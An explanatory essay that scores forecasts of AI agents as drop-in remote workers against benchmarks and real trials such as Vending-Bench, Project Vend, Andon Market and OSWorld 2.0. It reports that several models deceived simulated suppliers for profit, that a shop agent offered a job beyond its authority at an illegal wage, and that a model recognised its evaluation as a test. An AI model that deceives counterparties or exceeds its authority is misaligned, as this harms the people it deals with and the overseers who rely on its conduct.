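# Forecasts of AI agents as drop-in remote workers, and how they fared

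## What a drop-in remote worker is, and how to score a forecast of one

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can take over a job done at a computer and that an employer can manage like a human hire, without redesigning the work around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized the phrase in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and expected something of the kind by 2027. Between 2023 and 2026, heads of AI laboratories, forecasters and scenario writers made many related predictions, often in other terms, such as virtual employees, agents that would join the workforce, or an AI that could run a small business.

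Such predictions are hard to score as worded. "AI will do the work of a bookkeeper" can mean that a vendor will sell a product called an AI bookkeeper, that software will produce accounts worth paying for, or that a company will be able to leave its books to AI for a year. A vendor can sell an AI bookkeeper long before any company can safely leave its books to one, so the same forecast can look right or wrong depending on how a reader interprets it.

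### What the phrase adds to "AI agent"

An AI agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal, such as running code, operating software and sending messages, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. The model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a study of how to evaluate agents, divides the scaffold into prompts, tools and control logic. A scaffold can matter as much as the model inside it. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering problems, by itself and 14 to 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent.

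The model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by 2024. Text outside the window doesn't affect what the model does next unless the scaffold has stored it and brings it back.

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to plan, handle uncertain multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". A program that books one flight unaided would fit that definition, so an AI agent in this sense need not be able to do a whole job.

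Much of what an employer gets from a remote worker is missing from a description of her tasks. For example, a bookkeeper who works from home for a small company learns in her first weeks which suppliers invoice late and which director loses receipts. In March she remembers why she recorded an odd payment in February. The company trusts her with its bank login. She asks somebody when a payment fits no category, and when she finds an old mistake of hers, she corrects it and warns whoever relied on the figure. If the tax return turns out to be false, the company can question her and, if necessary, dismiss her.

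Aschenbrenner described an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat service), uses the company's software, and works alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a large project. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. After a month the same hire is useful, and he thought a very long context window might give a model the equivalent of that month.

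The software blogger ezyang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, is less sure that this kind of background is so easy to acquire. A senior engineer who arrives to lead a multi-year project starts by reading code and documents, questioning people and shadowing the staff on call. A coding assistant starts coding, as its users want, and most of them would be puzzled if it asked about other teams' priorities. On this account, the gap between an assistant and a colleague comes partly from what people ask of the assistant, and a better model would not close that part.

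"Drop-in" means that the employer does not have to change the job to fit the agent. Aschenbrenner contrasted such a worker with earlier AI tools, which he argued would take a lot of tedious effort because firms would have to change their workflows and build infrastructure to get value from them. This is a demanding condition. A company that rewrites its procedures as a checklist, limits the agent to one type of invoice and pays somebody to check every entry may save money, but its agent is not a drop-in worker, because the company has adapted its work to the agent as firms have always done with new software.

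### One bookkeeper, three kinds of claim

A product claim is a forecast that something sold or deployed as an AI worker will exist by a certain date. It is easy to meet because the seller chooses what to call an AI worker. Slack's *What Is an AI Employee?* (2025) defines an AI employee as software that uses artificial intelligence to complete digital tasks, which includes a lot of software that nobody would think of as staff. Mitchell's *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (2026) reported that the Boston company CollectivIQ launched "Digital Direct Reports" in August 2026. These are agents that each have a defined role, such as recruitment, project management or software engineering, and work across the business software employees already use. The launch is enough to settle a product claim, but a company's announcement of its own product is weak evidence that its recruiting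 agent recruits well.

A task claim is a claim that agents will deliver finished work to the standard expected of a paid person. For the bookkeeper, one such piece of work is closing a month's books. She matches the bank statement to the ledger, chases the items that do not match, posts adjustments and hands over accounts that an accountant will accept. Researchers test task claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked by a fixed method so that models can be compared. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* tests this kind of work with 100 month-end and bookkeeping tasks in simulated companies, 1,475 marking criteria and an average of 7.5 input files per task. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a cruder test, in which DualEntry, a vendor of accounting software, ran 19 general-purpose models through 101 accounting workflows. The best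 model reached 77.3% accuracy. DualEntry's co-founder concluded that models need a system of controls around them, and the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

A role claim is the claim that an agent will hold a job for weeks or months with no more supervision than a person needs. For example, an AI bookkeeper would keep the books for a year, and the accountant would check its work as often as he would check any competent employee's.

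A year of bookkeeping is partly one long task, not just a month's work done twelve times, because February opens with the balances on which January closed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains the difference in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. In a long task such as repairing a complex system, each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

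The effect appeared in AccountingBench, a test in which the research group Penrose Labs had language models close the books of a real business over one year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the models' balances were within 1% of an accountant's after the first month. Errors then compounded, and by the end the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Later models may well make fewer errors than the 2025 models Penrose tested, but any error that nobody corrects will still carry forward.

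Peak ability is the best an agent does on a task that is judged once it ends. Sustained competence is doing acceptable work in one role over a long period, including noticing and repairing one's own errors. Going by the Penrose figures, someone who saw only the first month would have thought the models were nearly fit for the job.

An agent that runs for a long time does not necessarily stay competent. *MerchantBench* tested eight language models with two scaffolds on running an online shop, in 48 simulated year-long runs. The best combination of model and scaffold finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting. Others failed to react to delayed feedback, or saved a mistaken assumption to memory and kept building on it.

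### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasts rely on a model's time horizon, which seems to connect performance on tasks to performance in a job. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR times paid experts on each task in a large set, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

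An eight-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. METR also denies that such a horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. Each task includes all the background needed, so eight hours on METR's scale is closer to a day's work by a new hire or freelancer than by someone who knows the project.

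In a METR note (2026), one of the original study's main authors argues that some work, plausibly including payroll, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The author also says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year time horizon would do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, since no task in the set involves a back-and-forth with a human. Time horizons are thus good evidence on task claims in the fields METR tests, but indirect evidence at best on role claims.

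### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast starts with its exact words, including hedges such as "may" and "could", and its deadline. If the wording leaves the date open, the deadline is the latest date it allows. The scorer then writes down what would count as success if the forecast is read as a product claim, as a task claim and as a role claim. The scorer looks at what happened only after that, and then gives one of four verdicts.

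- **Met:** the thing happened by the deadline. For a product claim the seller's own offer is proof enough; task and role claims need evidence of the work.
- **Partly met:** it happened in a narrower form than the words promised, for instance in one trade only, or with a person checking everything.
- **Missed:** the deadline passed and it had not happened. The verdict is the same when nobody has documented an agent in the job, since a vendor with such a record would have every reason to publish it.
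- **Not yet due:** the deadline lies ahead and the thing has not happened so far.

The verdict on a forecast depends only on what happened, but a hedge changes how much that verdict counts against the forecaster. If an event doesn't happen, someone who wrote that it "will" happen was wrong, but a single case can't show that someone who gave it a 30% chance was wrong. Forecasts of slow progress are scored the same way, so a forecast that agents would not hold jobs by a certain date is met if the date passes without such agents.

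An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on the kind of claim. Early in 2024, a software executive announces, "By the end of 2025, AI agents could be keeping the books of ordinary businesses." By that date, several vendors offer an "AI bookkeeper". The best agent closes one month's books to an accountant's satisfaction for six in ten clients. Every firm that left an agent in charge for longer has had to bring in an accountant to redo the books.

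| Kind of claim | What would count as success by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Product claim | A business can buy an agent sold as a bookkeeper | Met |
| Task claim | An agent closes a month's books to the standard a business pays a bookkeeper for | Partly met |
| Role claim | An agent keeps a business's books for months with no more supervision than a bookkeeper needs | Missed |

The executive will point to the top row and a critic to the bottom one. The critic's reading fits the wording better because keeping the books is a continuing duty, though the miss is less serious because the executive said "could". If the executive had said 2028, the product claim would still be met and the other two would not yet be due.

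### Whether an employee is the right picture

A serious objection to judging AI by this standard at all is that companies bundle tasks such as paying invoices and closing accounts into jobs because people do them. Software doesn't have to divide work that way. A forecast that an agent will be able to hold a bookkeeper's job may therefore be scored as missed year after year while software takes over most of the bookkeeping.

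Research from Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the objection some support. It combines survey answers from 277 accountants with detailed task data on 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI finalised monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those who worked by traditional methods, and supported more clients per week. No AI employee was involved, and the accountants stayed in charge. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so the software may not account for all 7.5 days.

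The objection may well be correct about where the value of AI lies, but it is a weaker defense of the forecasts. The forecasters chose the comparison to an employee themselves, and some of their conclusions depend on it. Aschenbrenner thought the economic gains might arrive in a sudden jump because a drop-in remote worker would need so little integration. The comparison also makes the claim testable. No event could refute the statement that AI will transform accounting, but businesses know roughly how often a bookkeeper needs help and which mistakes would get her fired, so they can tell whether an agent falls short.

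A drawback of the test is that we can infer little about employment from a missed role claim. A firm could split up the bookkeeper's job, give most of the tasks to software and leave the rest to its accountant. The bookkeeper would then lose her job even though no agent had taken it over.

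## Suleyman's 2023 test: an agent that runs a business

In the summer of 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a successor to the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. To pass Suleyman's version, an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He described the test in a column for *MIT Technology Review* and in his book *The Coming Wave*. According to ACS, the news site of the Australian Computer Society, he cared less about whether a machine was intelligent than about whether it could make "a meaningful impact in the world".

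This is a strong form of role claim. Unlike a bookkeeper, whose work an accountant checks, Suleyman's agent would run the whole business for months and make nearly every decision itself.

### The sums and the dates

According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI would devise an original product, write an e-commerce business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the instruction to the AI from Suleyman's book, which is to make $1 million on Amazon "in a few months with just a $100,000 investment".

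Suleyman gave more than one date. In the book, he expected an AI to pass the test within a year if people stepped in a few times over small matters, and "probably fully autonomously" in three to five years. The reviewer left out his caveats about bank accounts, which presumably allowed a person to open one for the agent. Fortune reported in June 2023 that he expected an AI to pass within two years, but did not mention how much human help he would allow. The book came out in September 2023, so the latest deadlines are September 2024 with some help, June 2025 for Fortune's version, and September 2028 for full autonomy.

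The wording also leaves open whether the $1 million is sales or profit. Profit is the more sensible reading, since a shop can sell $1 million of goods and still lose money. On that reading the test is much harder than holding a job, because very few human shopkeepers multiply their capital tenfold in a few months. An agent could fail it and still be a good shop manager. Most trials since 2023 have set the easier goal of running a small shop without losing money.

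### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The two founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses and that carried out most of the trials in this section.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers, checks its stock and reads its balance. A second agent stands in for the human who would fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices. The main agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes five to ten hours of real time and about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent cannot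 pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The simulation uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for instance, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts the result for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of goods in the machine.

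The score in the 2025 version was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours through the same interface.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
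| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models are long out of date, but their results still show how widely an agent's performance can vary between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comfortably beat the human on average, yet in its worst run it did not sell a single item. Its average also overstates its performance, because much of the net worth was unsold stock. Across all the runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. The human did only one run, so there is no measure of how much a person's results would vary. The player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but only a guess.

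Runs usually collapsed after a small misunderstanding. A supplier emailed an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited, or checked the inventory again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then found that the simulation was still charging the $2 fee and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Some agents recovered. After hundreds of idle messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed that its delivery had come, then made some sales. The collapses often came long after the agent's memory had filled up, so a full memory alone does not explain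 them.

Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It scores only the final account balance, so its results cannot be compared with those from 2025. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* added three models on 24 September 2026. GPT-6 Sol took second place, ahead of Claude Opus 5, with an average of $14,428. Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor.

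These returns are higher, as a multiple of the starting money, than the tenfold return Suleyman asked for. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much. But it took a year, a single vending machine has far lower costs and far less competition than a shop on Amazon, and the simulated customers can only behave as their formula allows. Andon Labs also estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the same simulation, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That figure does not come from a human run, but it is consistent with *MerchantBench*, in which agents also finished far behind people.

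Some of the profit came from conduct that a real supplier might take to court. Andon Labs found that all three models it added in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. When Suleyman restated his test in January 2026, he asked whether an agent could "legally" turn the $100,000 into $1 million (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). A high score on Vending-Bench 2 doesn't show whether the agent would meet that condition.

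Models have also begun to recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop, though knowing the rules may also inflate a model's score.

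*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests by other researchers, set in online shops, a supermarket and a shared warehouse. They have the same weakness as Vending-Bench, because each simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of.

### Claude's shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic tried the same business with real customers. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

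Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, most steeply after Claudius bought the cubes.

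On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team, then returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, Claudius also got software to track customers and orders, a web browser, a record of what each item had cost, and a tool to collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was instructing Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent designed and sold custom merchandise, often at a decent profit.

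A third agent, meant to act as chief executive and impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

Business improved all the same. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. But the agents' judgement was still poor outside routine sales. They nearly signed a contract to lock in the price of onions for January, a kind of deal US law has banned since 1958, before an employee warned them. Claudius had no authority to offer anyone a job, but it offered somebody work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below the legal minimum. Employees also had to step in when customers got the agents into trouble, and a person had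 to approve every purchase because Anthropic did not give Claudius the means to pay.

Anthropic noticed that its staff had grown tired of trying to trick the agent, which may explain part of the improvement, so it lent the system to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. They talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The journalists were unusually hostile customers, but a shop on Amazon is open to everybody, including people who make a living from refund fraud.

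### Shops with leases and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real store, Andon Market, in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude. The company gave Luna $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, and the goal of turning a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had a corporate credit card, chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with the camera off. Luna also arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted shortly after the opening that the store would make a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

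The founders were right. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the money remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about the same. The agent charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

The real loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. That is nearly as much as the shop's budget and sales combined, and it excludes stock and wages for the two full-time workers. Unless the landlord waived some of the rent, Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills separately.

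Luna's record as a manager shows the difference between doing a task and holding a role. It wrote an attendance policy when the store opened, then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts over several months without consequences. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies, and the company's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported the case in August as the agent's first firing. Luna could write a sensible policy and apply it when reminded, but a human manager would have noticed the lateness without a prompt. In July, after a change to the newer Claude Fable 5, Luna recorded a 91-minute delay in opening as "no issue".

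Andon Labs monitors the agent with a second system that flags broken rules, and etailment reports that the company has had to intervene several times over labour law. The workers are formally Andon Labs employees with guaranteed pay. These are decent protections, but they also mean that people do part of the agent's job as manager.

The company's other ventures have had similar problems. According to Fortune (2026), an agent at its Stockholm café advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The agent also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026) adds that it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

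The trial closest to Suleyman's idea is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models come up with their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. So far, the agents have managed to open shops but have found almost no customers. Eight of the shops that Andon Labs lists, including a funeral programme printer and a translation service, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total. The sums are so small that the shops had probably only just started, and one of them may yet do well.

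### A business plan from one prompt

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried something similar with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and described the trial in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He told the model to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

The model considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about planned park and water projects before cities asked for bids. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, compiled files on what equipment cities already owned and what they had paid, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. It then started to schedule the tasks that would build the business and asked permission to send public-records requests to local governments.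 Mollick then stopped it and asked for a demonstration instead.

Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick did not go ahead because he worried that the business would sell customers something poor, and he doubted that the infrastructure it relied on was ready. He guessed that he could make a real attempt at the business if he added a few hours of human work a week.

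That is a lot more than 20 minutes a month, and the difference matters for a claim that an agent can fill a role. A session that ends with a demonstration cannot show whether sales representatives would pay for the newsletter or renew after the first quarter, or what would happen when a county redesigns its website and the agent starts to collect last year's agendas. Somebody would have to notice the wrong issues, fix them and apologise to the subscribers. Luna's attendance policy is a warning because it was also a good document, and the agent then forgot about it.

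Planning a business and operating one seem to be partly separate skills, and Fable 5.2 is better at planning. Its 12th place on Vending-Bench 2 also supports this, but only weakly, because the model identified the run as a likely test.

### How the forecast scores

By November 2026, agents could write a good business plan, which a reader can judge in an afternoon. Agents have also traded profitably for a stretch, as in the best simulated years on Vending-Bench 2 and the later months of Project Vend. Nobody has documented an agent running a business that lasts, which would have to cover its rent, wages and AI bill, get through bad months, and correct its own mistakes without the laboratory's staff stepping in. Suleyman's forecast required at least a very profitable stretch, with hardly any help.

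| Version of the forecast | Latest deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million with a few minor human interventions | September 2024 | Missed |
| Passing the test, amount of help unstated | June 2025 | Missed |
| Doing it fully autonomously | September 2028 | Not yet due |

The table lists the forecast as a role claim. It doesn't work as a product claim, because Suleyman predicted that an agent would earn money, and a seller can't make that happen by calling its software a shopkeeper. The forecast was partly met by June 2025 if it is read as a task claim, which covers only the separate steps of inventing a product, planning, finding a supplier and selling. By then Claude could find suppliers and sell goods, though often at a loss.

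Someone whose agents had made $1 million on Amazon might keep quiet to avoid attracting competitors, so silence from such a person is weaker evidence than silence from a vendor. But AI companies would have every reason to advertise such a success. Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft AI, was still describing the test in January 2026 as the next milestone he was watching for, so he evidently didn't think anyone had passed.

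Suleyman was fairly confident about the year, writing "I think it will be done", but at the end of that year the best models were still losing track of deliveries to a simulated vending machine. Most people would fail his test, however, so missing it doesn't prove that agents were useless in business. The results at Andon Market count more against agents, since an ordinary manager might reasonably hope to break even.

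The remaining deadline is less than two years away. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly, and an agent that forgets its own rules in 2026 may well remember them in 2028. It would still have to find real customers, which the shops in Make Me a Million-Bench have struggled to do.

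## Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a drop-in remote worker by 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do almost any remote job by the end of 2027. He made the case in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

### From chatbot to colleague

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, scaled up to account for algorithms that get more out of the same hardware. He counted its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Bigger clusters of chips and better algorithms had each added about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a threefold increase. At that combined rate, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023. His best guess was higher, about 100,000-fold, which assumed investment would push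 computing power above its long-run trend.

Models had gained a similar amount between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compared that change to a preschooler growing into a smart high-school student, though he admitted the comparison was very imperfect. He thought another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates in their own fields.

Aschenbrenner argued that more compute alone would only produce a cleverer chatbot. To build an AI that could work as a colleague, developers also had to remove the limits that keep a capable model from being useful, which he called unhobbling. For example, language models did badly on hard maths problems when they had to answer immediately, and did better once researchers had them write out the steps. He also cited METR's results on a set of agent tasks. The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI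 released, which had received further training, succeeded on 20%. Better training, tools and scaffolds later raised that to nearly 40%.

At the end of this process, Aschenbrenner expected "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". He gave no date there, but in the chapter's conclusion he wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he added that it could automate "basically all cognitive jobs", meaning all jobs that can be done remotely.

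Aschenbrenner hedged this forecast more than his tone suggests. He opened the chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" rather than certain, and near the end he warned that "the error bars are large". Developers might run out of training data, the long trends might break, or unhobbling might stall, leaving expert chatbots that never become coworkers.

Aschenbrenner wrote that before a chatbot could be a colleague, it had to use a computer, think for much longer before answering, and learn how a particular company works.

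### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner thought computer use was the most straightforward of these. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person in a box who could only exchange text messages. A model that could see and operate a screen could join video calls, read shared documents and use whatever software the company already had. The employer would not have to connect it to each program separately, which is much of what "drop-in" means.

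By 2026, agents did this well in short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks drawn from a benchmark whose tasks typically take people about two minutes. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab built 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old company website. It has to read the policy, match receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank statement and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. Halfway through, a new email changes the claim, and the agent should ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

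A grading program checks each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed.

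The models did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues plotted completed any task that takes a person more than about two and three-quarter hours.

Newer models have done better, but sources disagree about how much. In November 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, listed Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with very different results and no explanation. Steel.dev, which tracks scores from many sources, notes that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, so the two entries may come from different releases.

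| Model | Source | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 72.6% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. It isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which is less than a third as high, because OpenAI reported the partial score and used only the tasks in the August release that work without internet access.

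An agent can earn a high partial score without finishing any tasks. If it passes 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task, its partial score is 74% and its completion rate is zero. An employer who receives an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong total still has to redo it. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the entries with partial scores between 68% and 74% fully completed 31% to 39% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra may well be in the same range, but that is a guess based on other models and a different selection of tasks.

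The June agents usually clicked and typed competently. According to Yuan and colleagues, they failed because they dropped a stated requirement, missed information that arrived partway through the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. One agent published the code it was asked to publish but included a secret access key. A person who regularly did any of these things would not keep the job for long, even if she used the software well.

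### Thinking for longer

In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred thousand tokens equal a working week and several million equal months. A model that could use that many tokens well could work on a project independently, try an approach, detect when it had failed and deliver a finished result. A manager could then delegate to it instead of prompting it every few minutes.

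Aschenbrenner thought that "a small amount of" reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, might teach a model to plan and correct its own errors. That was a thin plan, since keeping a model on course for weeks is most of the problem. But his forecast that models would think for longer was good. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, months after the essay, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Dubach gives him credit even after allowing for what people inside the San Francisco laboratories already knew.

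His conversion from tokens to working time has held up less well. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000 tokens per task. At 100 tokens a minute, that is 37 hours for tasks that typically take a skilled person under two. The model completed only a fifth of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model's tokens include commands as well as reasoning, and it has to put into words things that a person takes in at a glance. Even so, the number of tokens a model can use is a poor predictor of how long a job it can finish.

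Self-correction, which Aschenbrenner had hoped a little training would provide, was rare. No model that Yuan and colleagues examined devoted more than 7% of its activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. Using more tokens mainly raised the partial score. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% with about 37,000 tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens and scored about five points higher, though it also finished more tasks. These models date from the first half of 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has already improved on their results.

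### Learning how a company works

An AI worker, like a new hire, would start out knowing nothing about the company. Aschenbrenner proposed to solve this with a very long context window. An AI bookkeeper, for example, would read three years of ledgers and related emails before recording a payment. His best evidence was that Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window.

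A footnote in the chapter identifies a weakness in this idea. Someone who studies a textbook and does the exercises gains a lasting skill, but models had no equivalent way to move what they had read into their weights, the numbers set in training. Unless that changes, whatever an agent learns on the job remains text that it has to find and read again.

Models now read long texts accurately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test in which a model must find the right one of eight similar passages in up to a million tokens of text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. When the context window filled up, earlier models summarised their work, and the summary could leave out details such as why a repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows, though this feature was experimental at launch.

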